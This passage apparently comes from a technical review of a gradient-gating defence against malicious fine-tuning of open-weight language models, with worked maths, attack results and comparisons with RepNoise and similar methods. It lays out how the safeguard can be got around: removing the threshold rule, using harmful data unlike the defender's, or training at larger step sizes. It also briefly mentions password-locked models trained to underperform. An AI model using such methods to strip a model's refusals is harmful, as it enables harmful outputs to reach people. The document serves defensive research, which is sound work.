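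Adding a third harmful vector outside the plane, such as $(1, 0, 0.5)$, would leave no direction perpendicular to all three, and $W$ would be zero. When the build set is too varied to have an exact null space, Huang and colleagues use the directions in which the harmful hidden states are smallest, so $hW$ is small for those states but not exactly zero.

### The cubic layer

The cubic layer transforms each token's hidden state $h$ into

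$$O(h) = (hWh^{\mathsf T})\,h$$

The expression in brackets is a single number $s$. It equals the squared length of $hW$, so it is never negative. The layer multiplies $h$ by $s$, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. The layer is named for the three times $h$ appears in the formula.

Because it appears three times, a small change in $h$ affects the output in three ways, and the gradient has three terms. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, the gradient at its input is

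$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = (Gh^{\mathsf T})\,hW^{\mathsf T} + (hG^{\mathsf T})\,hW + (hW^{\mathsf T}h^{\mathsf T})\,G$$

The first two terms come from the change in $s$, which contains $h$ twice, and the third comes from the change in the vector that $s$ multiplies. Suppose that $hW = hW^{\mathsf T} = 0$, as for a hidden state in the build set. The first term is a multiple of $hW^{\mathsf T}$ and the second is a multiple of $hW$, so both are zero. The third is also zero, because the number that multiplies $G$ contains $hW^{\mathsf T}$. The whole gradient is therefore zero for any finite $G$.

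When $hW$ is small but not zero, the three terms don't shrink equally fast. For example, let $h = (2, 1, 0.1)$ and $G = (1, 1, 1)$, with $hW = (0, 0, 0.1)$ and $s = 0.01$. Then $Gh^{\mathsf T} = 3.1$. The first two terms are $(0, 0, 0.31)$ each and the third is $(0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$, so the total is $(0.01, 0.01, 0.63)$. The cubic layer cuts the first two coordinates of the gradient by 99% but the third by only 37%. Even on its own, the layer suppresses gradients unevenly near the harmful examples and blocks them fully only where $hW$ is exactly zero.

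### Restoring the hidden states

The cubic layer turns $(2, 1, 0.1)$ into $(0.02, 0.01, 0.001)$, which is a hundred times shorter. Later parts of the model may depend on the length, so a second component, the inverse adapter, restores it. The adapter receives only the shortened vector $y = sh$ and has to find $s$ from that. It can do so because

$$yWy^{\mathsf T} = s^2\,(hWh^{\mathsf T}) = s^3$$

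The cube root of $yWy^{\mathsf T}$ is therefore $s$, and dividing $y$ by it gives back the original vector:

$$h = y\,(yWy^{\mathsf T})^{-1/3}$$

In the example, $yWy^{\mathsf T} = 0.001^2 = 10^{-6}$. Raising this to the power $-1/3$ gives 100, and $100 \times (0.02, 0.01, 0.001) = (2, 1, 0.1)$, as expected.

The formula needs no training, but it fails when $s = 0$. The cubic layer turns both $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$ into the zero vector, so the original vector cannot be recovered from the output. Huang and colleagues report that exact zeros practically never occurred in their experiments, because the null space was approximate and computers round numbers.

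Huang and colleagues tested the restoration on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered 2,000 questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. Qwen got 66.0% right and Llama 60.0%, both with and without the added components. Huang and colleagues also compared restored hidden states and predictions with those of the original model on 500 harmless examples, using six protected models, one for each combination of the two base models and three harmful datasets. The most likely next token was the same every time.

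This full agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The output layers of these models multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add no constant, so changing a hidden state's length scales every token's score by the same positive factor and leaves their order unchanged. The top token would have stayed the same even without the adapter, unless the numbers became small enough for rounding to matter. The reported match in direction between the original and restored vectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the cubic layer never changes a vector's direction.

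The size of the error in the hidden states is a better test because it would reveal a vector of the wrong length. The error ranged from about 0.000015% to 0.28% of the vector's length, so the adapter does what the formula predicts, at least on harmless text.

### The threshold rule

In practice the gate decides by how large $hW$ is compared with $h$. Huang and colleagues define

$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

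where the double bars stand for length, and choose a threshold $\tau$. The backward gate then replaces the gradient by

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r(h) \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} & \text{if } r(h) > \tau \end{cases}$$

The ratio lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the length of $h$, so $(2, 1, 0.1)$ and $(200, 100, 10)$ get the same ratio. With an exact null space, it is the sine of the angle between $h$ and the span of the harmful hidden states. In the three-dimensional example, that span is the plane of the first two coordinates, so a threshold of 0.05 makes the protected region everything within about 2.9 degrees of the plane.

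For a real text, $h$ is the whole table of token vectors, and each length in the formula is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The definition therefore gives one ratio, and so one decision, for the whole text. The square of this ratio is a weighted average of the tokens' squared ratios, with more weight on tokens with longer vectors.

Here is how the rule treats five hidden states, each standing for a whole text, with $\tau = 0.05$:

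| Hidden state | Actual type | $\lVert hW \rVert$ | $\lVert h \rVert$ | $r(h)$ | Gradient | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1, 0)$ | harmful | 0 | 2.236 | 0 | blocked | yes |
| $(2, 1, 0.1)$ | harmful | 0.1 | 2.238 | 0.045 | blocked | yes |
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | harmless | 1 | 1.732 | 0.577 | passes | yes |
| $(3, 0, 0.1)$ | harmless | 0.1 | 3.002 | 0.033 | blocked | no |
| $(1, 0, 0.5)$ | harmful | 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.447 | passes | no |

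The gate blocks the gradients of two out of three harmful examples, which is its harmful block rate. It lets through the gradients of one out of two harmless examples, which is its safe pass rate.

The second example was not in the build set, but the gate blocks it because it lies close to one that was. A defender has to hope for this kind of generalization. The two errors have different causes. The gate blocks $(3, 0, 0.1)$ because it lies close to the plane of the two harmful vectors from which we built $W$, though it is not particularly close to either vector. That plane also contains $(3, 0, 0) = 1.8 \times (2, 1, 0) - 0.6 \times (1, 3, 0)$. The protected region contains every linear combination of the harmful hidden states in the build set, including those that no harmful text would produce. The gate fails to block $(1, 0, 0.5)$ because its third component is 0.5, while that component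 is zero in both build vectors.

No single threshold fixes both errors. To block $(1, 0, 0.5)$, the threshold must be at least 0.447, but to let $(3, 0, 0.1)$ through, it must be below 0.033. The ratio measures only how closely a text's hidden states resemble those in the build set, and the gate uses no other evidence of whether the text is harmful.

### What happens to the gradient without the rule

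The threshold rule does most of the blocking, because the inverse adapter cancels the cubic layer's effect on the gradient. A gradient flowing back from the loss passes through the adapter first, so the adapter undoes this effect before the gradient reaches the cubic layer.

The simplest case has one dimension and $W = 1$. The cubic layer then computes $h^3$ and the adapter computes the cube root, so together they return $h$ and their combined slope is 1. At $h = 0.1$, the slope of the cube is $3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$, which alone would strongly suppress the gradient. But the slope of the cube root at $0.1^3 = 0.001$ is $1/0.03 \approx 33.3$, and by the chain rule the two slopes multiply to 1.

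The same is true in any number of dimensions. Write $A$ for the adapter. Wherever $hWh^{\mathsf T} > 0$,

$$A(O(h)) = h$$

A small enough change in $h$ keeps $hWh^{\mathsf T}$ positive, so the equation also holds for all hidden states near $h$, and we can differentiate both sides:

$$\frac{\partial A(O(h))}{\partial h} = I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so the gradient from the output layer passes unchanged to the Transformer layers. This holds however small $r(h)$ is, as long as it isn't zero.

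Readers who distrust the shortcut can follow a gradient through both components. Let $g$ be the gradient at the adapter's output. Differentiating the adapter's formula gives the gradient that reaches the cubic layer:

$$G = \frac{g}{s} - \frac{2}{3}\,\frac{gh^{\mathsf T}}{s^2}\,hW$$

For $h = (2, 1, 0.1)$, $s = 0.01$ and $g = (1, 1, 1)$, the first part is $(100, 100, 100)$ and the second is $(0, 0, 2066.67)$, so $G = (100, 100, -1966.67)$. This is far larger than the $(1, 1, 1)$ we assumed when looking at the cubic layer alone. In the three-term formula, $Gh^{\mathsf T} = 200 + 100 - 196.67 = 103.33$, so the first two terms are $(0, 0, 10.33)$ each. The third is $0.01 \times G = (1, 1, -19.67)$. The three terms add up to $(1, 1, 1)$, the gradient we started with.

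So without the threshold rule, $(2, 1, 0.1)$, a harmful example just inside the protected region, would train the Transformer layers exactly as it would in the original model. The rule sets its gradient to zero.

The derivation excludes hidden states for which $hWh^{\mathsf T}$ is exactly zero. At these states, the cubic layer's slope is zero and the adapter's is infinite, so the formulas don't determine an output and the programmer has to choose one. If the program outputs a zero vector, the model loses the token's hidden state and its answers change. If it outputs the original $h$, the two components together leave every hidden state unchanged, so the derivative is the identity at these states too. Neither choice preserves the model's answers while making the gradient zero.

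Rounding doesn't produce a block either. When $hW$ is very small, the computation subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, like the 20.67 and 19.67 in the third coordinate above. The result can be inaccurate, but there is no reason for it to be close to zero, let alone reliably so.

Dropping the adapter would probably not help in the two models that Huang and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both normalise the final hidden states to a standard size before the output layer. If the cubic layer comes just before this step, as the description implies, the normalisation undoes the rescaling, so the output is the same function of $h$ as before, with the same derivative. The exception is when the vector is so short that a small constant in the normalisation formula matters.

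### How general the argument is

The argument also holds without cubes. If a differentiable layer reproduces its input throughout some region, its derivative there is the identity, however the layer is built. The match must hold throughout the region because matching outputs at isolated points do not determine the gradient.

Wang (2026) proves in *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* that changing a model's output layer can change the gradient that an example sends back into the rest of the model, even if the output and loss on that example stay the same. Wang also gives the exact amount by which the gradient changes. For example, suppose the output is the dot product of $h = (2, 1, 0)$ with a weight vector. The weights $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 5)$ both give an output of 3, but they send back gradients proportional to $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 5)$.

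A layer could, in principle, give the right output for every example on a finite list of harmful texts and still have a true derivative of zero at each of them. It would have to be flat around the hidden states of those texts, so hidden states close to any one of them would all get the same output. Training on any other data would shift the hidden states, and the outputs would then be wrong.

Nearly correct outputs also do not determine a layer's derivative. A layer that rounded each coordinate to the nearest thousandth, but only inside the protected region, would hardly change the model's answers, yet its derivative would be zero almost everywhere in that region. The small errors in the restoration tests therefore do not show, on their own, that gradients pass through unchanged. That conclusion rests on the adapter's formula, which is an exact inverse. A rounding layer would be an alternative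 to the cubic layer, but probably not a more durable one, because training with rounded numbers is common and programs for it routinely use the identity's derivative in place of the true one. Whether the layer blocked the gradients would again depend on how the person training the model computed them.

A method can also shrink gradients without an override if it is allowed to change the model's answers more. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* moves the inputs of selected activation functions to where those functions are flat or nearly flat, which makes their ordinary derivatives small.

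### Where the authors' explanation differs

Huang and colleagues attribute the blocking entirely to the cubic layer, while the adapter only restores the forward computation. The threshold rule approximates the ideal case in which $hW$ is exactly zero. They say the rule is needed because the exact null space disappears as the number of harmful examples grows, and because limited numerical precision leaves small gradients that backpropagation can then amplify.

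This is a fair description of the cubic layer in isolation, since the three terms vanish when $hW = 0$ and $G$ is finite. But they treat $G$ as independent of $h$, whereas with the adapter in place $G$ grows as $hW$ shrinks. As they say, the adapter adds no blocking, but it also removes the blocking that the cubic layer would have provided. It is probably also the main source of the amplification they mention. In the example, it multiplies two coordinates of the gradient by 100 and the third by almost 2,000 before the cubic layer brings them back down. The threshold rule therefore discards a full-size gradient rather than one that has nearly vanished.

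The disagreement may be partly over names. If "cubic layer" includes the threshold rule, then the cubic layer does block gradients. Their measurements stand either way, because they used the rule in all their tests of resistance to harmful training, but for the same reason those tests do not establish which part did the blocking. One could check this directly by switching the rule off and comparing the gradients of harmful examples in the protected and original models. If the derivation is right, the two sets of gradients should agree up to rounding error.

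A provider therefore has to protect the threshold rule, because the other two components block nothing without it, even if both are intact. Deleting the cubic layer and the adapter together, while keeping $W$ to compute $r(h)$, would leave the outputs and the blocking unchanged. This also weakens the case for fusing the adapter with neighbouring layers. Fusion might make the cubic layer's rescaling hard to remove, but the threshold rule can be absent even when the rescaling is still in place.

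### Layers with two separate rules

Software for training neural networks allows this kind of mismatch between a layer and its gradient. PyTorch (2017), a widely used library, lets programmers add an operation by writing one function for the forward computation and another for the gradient, and it doesn't require the second to be the derivative of the first. The documentation recommends checking the gradient with a tool that changes the inputs slightly and measures how the outputs respond. This check would find a mismatch in the gated layer at $(2, 1, 0.1)$. Raising the third input coordinate by 0.001 raises the third output coordinate by 0.001, so the measured slope is 1, while the gate gives 0.

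Researchers have used such layers on purpose for over a decade. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another kind, such as photographs. They added a second classifier that tried to tell the two kinds apart, and between it and the rest of the network they placed a layer with these properties:

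$$R_\lambda(x) = x, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dx} = -\lambda I$$

The layer $R_\lambda$ passes its input on unchanged but reverses the gradient by multiplying it by $-\lambda$, so the network learns features that make the second classifier's task harder. Ganin and Lempitsky call $R_\lambda$ a "pseudo-function" and point out that its equations for the forward and backward passes are incompatible. A backward gate is the same kind of pseudo-function, but it multiplies the gradient by 0 for blocked examples and by 1 for all others.

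A closer relative is the method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use to control which parts of a network learn from which data. They multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the example and leave the forward computation alone. For a layer output $a$ and a mask $m$ of 0 or 1, they compute

$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where stop gives back the same value but tells the program to treat it as a constant. The result is always $a$, but the gradient gets through only if $m = 1$. Huang and colleagues' rule is equivalent to setting $m = 0$ whenever $r(h) \le \tau$.

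Cloud and colleagues also show that such masks can be effective. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They used a mask so that the digits 0 to 4 trained only the first half of the numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the second, and they added a penalty that favoured small values. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. The mask had kept almost all information about the digits 0 to 4 out of the second half, even though the network had processed them during training.

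In that experiment, the people who designed the mask also ran the training and wanted the mask to work, whereas someone training an open-weight model may want it to fail. A related problem, called gradient masking, occurs in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that some defences make a model's gradients useless for finding such inputs but leave the inputs as effective as before. The backward gate similarly hides a gradient that still exists.

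## How much harmful data the protected region covers

The gate blocks any example whose ratio $r(h)$ is at or below the threshold $\tau$. To stop malicious fine-tuning, harmful examples must produce hidden states in a region where few harmless examples do. This must also be true of harmful examples the defender has never seen. Huang and colleagues' main experiments hardly test this second condition, because the defender already had every example the attacker used.

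### Results of the attacks

Huang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with harmful question-and-answer pairs from three public collections: JailbreakBench, HarmBench (which they call HarmfulBench) and the unsafe part of BeaverTails. They ran the same attacks on models without a defence and on models with Booster, RepNoise or Antibody, three published methods that retrain a model before release. These are the attack success rates:

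| Model | Defence | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | *Before the attack* | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | None | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.215 |
| | Booster | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| | RepNoise | 0.53 | – | 0.38 |
| | Antibody | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.135 |
| | Gate | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Before the attack* | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.035 |
| | None | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
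| | Booster | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.435 |
| | RepNoise | 0.08 | – | – |
| | Antibody | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| | Gate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.035 |

A dash marks a model so badly damaged that its rate would mean little. On Llama with JailbreakBench, the attack raised the rate from 0.01 to 0.74 without a defence, to 0.62 with Booster and to 0.08 with RepNoise. With Antibody the rate ended at 0.00, slightly better than with the gate, but only the gate left the rate unchanged in all six cases.

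The method also blocks some harmless data. The safe pass rate, the share of harmless data the method lets through, was 100% for both models on JailbreakBench and HarmBench, but 79% for Qwen and 69% for Llama on BeaverTails. Someone fine-tuning the protected Llama on harmless data like that in BeaverTails would lose almost a third of it without any warning.

### Why the rates did not change

In these tests, the threshold was the largest ratio that any of the defender's harmful examples produced, so the gate blocked all of them. On JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples the defender had used to build the region. On BeaverTails, the defender built the region from 100 examples and used another 100 to help set the threshold, and the attacker again trained on examples the defender held. The attacker trained only the last five Transformer layers, which all come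 before the gate.

The gate blocked every example, so those layers received no gradient. The attack therefore didn't change the model, apart from any slight shrinking of the weights that the optimiser applies regardless of the gradient, and the attack success rate was almost guaranteed to stay the same.

The tests confirm that the gate works as designed when the defender has the attacker's data, and Huang and colleagues state openly that they tested this setting. But the comparison with the other defences is uneven because Booster, RepNoise and Antibody have no rule that switches off learning from particular examples. Models protected by those defences had to withstand the training itself.

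### Choosing the threshold

The defender computes the ratio for each of $n$ harmful reference examples, sorts the ratios from smallest to largest, $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_n$, and chooses a target $b$ for the harmful block rate. The threshold is then

$$\tau_b = r_{\lceil bn \rceil}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose ten harmful and ten harmless examples have these ratios, in thousandths:

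- harmful: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9, 3.6
- harmless: 1.7, 2.2, 2.8, 3.3, 3.9, 4.4, 5.0, 5.8, 6.1, 7.0

A target of 90% puts the threshold at the ninth harmful ratio, 1.9, and blocks one harmless example, so the safe pass rate is 90%. A target of 100% raises the threshold to 3.6 to include a single unusual harmful example. This blocks four harmless examples and lowers the safe pass rate to 60%.

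A protected region that covers less than 100% of the harmful data can leave an attacker enough examples to remove the model's refusals. At a coverage target of 95%, an attacker with 1,000 examples like the defender's would have about 50 that train the model normally, and a few dozen can be enough.

Even the strict setting lets some new examples through. Suppose a new harmful example comes from the same source as the defender's $n$ calibration examples, and none of them were used to build the region. The chance that the new example has the largest ratio is then $1/(n+1)$. With 100 calibration examples, as on BeaverTails, about one in a hundred new examples should escape. This low rate applies only to attackers whose data resemble the defender's. It does not apply to JailbreakBench and HarmBench, where the calibration examples were also used to build the region and so had unusually small ratios.

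### How many examples fit

The exact construction needs a direction perpendicular to every hidden state in the build set. If hidden states have $D$ coordinates and the stacked matrix has rank $\rho$, meaning that $\rho$ of its rows are linearly independent, then the null space has dimension $D - \rho$. Each token adds a row, which raises the rank by one unless it is a linear combination of earlier rows. Once the rank reaches $D$, no such direction remains.

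Huang and colleagues added examples to each build set one at a time until it no longer had a null space. The table shows the largest build sets that still had one, and the average length of their examples.

| Model | Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 91 | 11,744 | 129 |
| | BeaverTails | 45 | 8,067 | 179 |
| | HarmBench | 14 | 5,503 | 393 |
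| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 73 | 9,239 | 127 |
| | BeaverTails | 35 | 6,256 | 179 |
| | HarmBench | 13 | 4,671 | 359 |

Qwen3-14B's hidden states have 5,120 coordinates and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096. On HarmBench, both models had no new directions left soon after that many tokens, so almost every token had added one. JailbreakBench took more tokens to reach that point, probably because its examples repeat more. For instance, if every example opens with the same words, those words produce identical hidden states each time and add new directions only the first time.

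The length of HarmBench's examples explains more of its low limits than their diversity, which is the cause Huang and colleagues give. For Qwen, the JailbreakBench limit is 6.5 times the HarmBench limit. HarmBench examples are about three times as long, which leaves a factor of about two to be explained by the variety of their tokens. A few dozen examples cannot represent everything a developer would want to block.

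The approximate version, which uses the directions in which the harmful hidden states are smallest, removes this hard limit. It finds them with the singular value decomposition, which orders perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ by how strongly the harmful hidden states extend along each:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \sum_{h} (h v_i)^2$$

The sum runs over all tokens in the build set. An exact null-space direction has $\sigma_i = 0$. For Qwen on BeaverTails, with a threshold that blocked 95% of the build set, the safe pass rate was still 100% at about 200 examples but fell to just over 60% at 500.

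This decline is expected, because the method chooses directions using only harmful text. Suppose harmful hidden states typically measure 0.001 along one direction and harmless ones 0.02, while both measure 0.0005 along another. The method ranks the second direction higher, although only the first helps to tell them apart. As the build set grows more varied, the directions along which its hidden states are close to zero are increasingly those along which all text is close to zero. Huang and colleagues expect that, with a large enough build set, harmful and harmless ratios will overlap too much for any fixed threshold to separate them.

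### Recognising harm or recognising the build set

Because the ratio measures only resemblance to the build set, a region built from ninety recipes would distinguish those recipes from most other texts just as well. The perfect results on JailbreakBench and HarmBench could also come from this resemblance alone. In the JailbreakBench tests, the build set of 100 was only slightly above the exact limits of 91 and 73, so the ratios were bound to be tiny. A region built from harmless examples would be a useful control.

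BeaverTails is a better test because half of the defender's examples were not used to build the region. For Qwen, Huang and colleagues found that these examples tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so the region extends somewhat beyond the build set. But blocking all of them lowered the safe pass rate to 79%. Part of the drop may come from the harmless examples, since Huang and colleagues note that harmless BeaverTails samples are harder to separate than Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

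*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) studies how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer, and finds that the pattern for everyday chat requests is quite different from the pattern for harmful prompts. JailbreakBench's own harmless prompts, many of which touch on drugs or crime, are much closer to the harmful ones. A test on general instructions could therefore greatly overstate how much of a toxicologist's or security researcher's harmless text would pass.

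The thresholds are also very small, ranging from 0.00044 to 0.0046. At the highest, the gate's decision depends on about 0.002% of a hidden state's squared length. Nearly a third of the harmless BeaverTails examples fell below that threshold on Llama. So harmful and harmless texts are not far apart in this space, and the gate relies on a slight difference along directions in which both have only small components. Huang and colleagues warn that minor changes in the format of the data can defeat the gate.

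### When later training moves the hidden states

The matrix $W$ and the threshold are fixed at release, but fine-tuning can still change the layers that produce the hidden states. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the harmful hidden state $(2, 1, 0.1)$ had a ratio of 0.045, just below a threshold of 0.05. If training on other data moved it to $(2, 1, 0.2)$, its ratio would be 0.089 and the gate would let it through, even though the text had not changed.

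Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen on BeaverTails. They froze the strict threshold and continued training at three step sizes:

| Step size | Safe pass rate at the end | Harmful block rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Updates with the smallest step size changed almost nothing. The middle step size, which was also used in the attacks, moved more harmless examples into the protected region. At the largest step size, every example was outside the region, so the gate no longer blocked anything.

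The paper describes the training data for this test in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, a small fraction of the harmful examples are unlike the defender's and fall outside the region. If so, those few examples can open the gate to the rest. According to the appendix, the continued training data are benign but differ from the data used for calibration, in which case a legitimate user could disable the gate by accident. Either problem would be serious, but collecting more harmful examples would reduce only the first.

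In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues did use benign data, training both models on Alpaca for four epochs (passes through the data) at the middle step size. The safe pass rate stayed at 95% or higher in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and above 75% for Llama on BeaverTails. However, they adjusted the threshold at every check so that it always blocked 95% of the harmful examples, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded. For Qwen, the required threshold rose during training, so a fixed threshold would have blocked fewer harmful examples.

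Most of this change came early in training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the hidden-state direction that governs refusals also moves sharply in the first epoch and more slowly afterwards. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider fine-tune the model on benign data before release and set the threshold after the early shift. This should help if later users train on similar data, but other data could still move the hidden states differently.

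Work on guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, suggests that fine-tuning affects the separation between harmful and harmless hidden states differently in different models. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. In IBM's Granite Guardian, the distance between the average harmful and harmless hidden states fell to zero, and refusals fell from 85% to 0%. All its answers became off-topic or incoherent, so the model seems to have broken down completely. The separation only weakened in LlamaGuard. It increased slightly in WildGuard, yet refusals still fell from 35% to 5%. The refusal figures come from only 20 harmful prompts, but they suggest that hidden states can stay separate while the model's behaviour gets worse.

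### Do harmful texts have a region of their own?

*SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another defence that works through hidden states. It states that safe and unsafe responses occupy different regions of a model's representation space, citing *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025). Fay and colleagues instead compared ordinary inputs with inputs containing a hidden second instruction and, in another experiment, two states of models trained to underperform until given a password. They could tell these apart almost perfectly, but a hidden instruction may be recognisable because it is an extra instruction, whether or not it is harmful. Their main method also describes the shape of clouds of 4,096 hidden states at a time, while a gate has to judge a single example.

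Shin and colleagues' evidence shows that training can create a region. They trained a model so that malicious prompts produced hidden states close to a chosen target and harmless prompts stayed away from it. Malicious fine-tuning then changed the hidden states for malicious prompts relatively little. Their similarity to the hidden states before fine-tuning was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for Booster. Huang and colleagues' gate needs an ordinary model to have such a region, which this result does not establish. Stable hidden states alone also do not make a model safe. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a test in which harmful training restored harmful behaviour even though hidden states moved less than in benign training.

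Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for a region that occurs naturally. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they found one direction associated with how harmful a request is and another associated with refusing it. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed this internal signal, which is encouraging for any defence that must keep recognising harm during an attack. But the signal was clear only at the last token of the request. In a post on the paper, under the same title, they add that the harmfulness direction can differ between kinds of risk, so a region built from one kind might miss another.

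The main evidence on the other side comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They ran mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts, 5,000 of each, through Llama and Qwen models and compared the main directions of the resulting hidden states. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the main directions of two sets as perpendicular columns of length 1, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ columns, the overlap is

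$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\mathsf T} Q_W \rVert^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The overlap measure is 0 if the two sets share no directions and 1 if one set's directions contain the other's. If harmful prompts had a region of their own, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with mathematics. They did not do so consistently, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set. The result held in further checks with other layers, other token positions and harmless prompts designed to test refusals.

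Ponkshe and colleagues found the same entanglement in the weights. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, they kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along the half of the directions that alignment had changed most. Both harmful training and mathematics training were more effective with these directions than with a random half. The harmfulness score was 1.92 instead of 1.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, and mathematics accuracy was 55% instead of 53%. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable from general learning, and that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits.

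The conclusion is too strong for hidden states, because two sets can share their main directions and still be easy to separate. Nor is linear separability what the gate needs. In these two made-up cases, $x$ varies between 2 and 4 and $W$ keeps only the second coordinate:

| Harmful | Harmless | Main directions | Can a straight line separate them? | Can the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x, 0.1)$ | $(x, -0.1)$ | nearly the same | yes | no |
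| $(x, \pm 0.01)$ | $(x, \pm 0.5)$ | nearly the same | no | yes |

The gate uses only the length of $hW$, so it cannot distinguish 0.1 from −0.1. It can separate the second pair, where harmless states lie on both sides of the harmful ones. It needs a set of directions in which harmful hidden states are consistently smaller than harmless ones. Neither Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction nor Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap shows whether such directions exist for harmful text in general. The overlap helps explain why the gate's thresholds are so small, since harmful and harmless texts share most of the space.

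### Harm or phrasing

Even a clear separation between harmful and harmless hidden states may come from something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last layer's hidden states to tell malicious questions from ordinary ones. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new questions from their training datasets. But on Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca recognised only 29% of HarmBench's malicious questions.

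To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of questions but kept the surrounding wording, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama classifier trained on HarmBench classified 79% of these harmless questions as malicious, but only 2% when the researchers also changed the phrasing. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar case outside safety, in which classifiers perfectly separated three kinds of reasoning, but only by detecting the format of the tasks.

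These figures come from trained classifiers run on questions without answers, so they do not apply directly to the gate. But the gate uses the same layer and, in one case, the same model and collections of harmful text. A convincing test would build the region from one collection, freeze the threshold and measure the block rate on another collection, using harmless examples that match the harmful ones in topic and phrasing.

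The last layer may also be a poor place to detect harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B recognised HarmBench prompts well in the middle layers but less well in the first and last, and that classifiers on Qwen2-7B did worse overall. *DataShield* (2026), a method for filtering fine-tuning data that some of Huang's co-authors helped develop, combines several layers because a single layer may miss relevant signals. Moving the gate to a middle layer might therefore improve its coverage, but would leave every later layer open to harmful training.

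## Other ways to constrain training through hidden states

The gate that Huang and colleagues built interferes only with the gradient and leaves the model's hidden states as they are. A developer can instead retrain the ordinary weights before release, so that harmful text produces hidden states that the model has trouble learning from. An attacker then has no separate component to remove, but can still reverse the developer's changes with further training.

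### Turning harmful hidden states into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed an early defence of this kind, called RepNoise. They started from evidence that refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the hidden states, where fine-tuning can easily reconnect it to the output. If those hidden states carried no information about the harmful text, there would be nothing to reconnect. RepNoise retrains the model with a loss made of three terms:

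$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless answers, which keeps the model useful. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely. The noise term measures how far the hidden states of harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, and training reduces this distance. RepNoise computes the noise and ascent terms at every layer. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the terms' relative weights.

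The defender needs a harmful answer and a refusal for each harmful question. RepNoise applies the noise and ascent terms only to the harmful answers, not the questions, so that the model can still interpret the questions it refuses.

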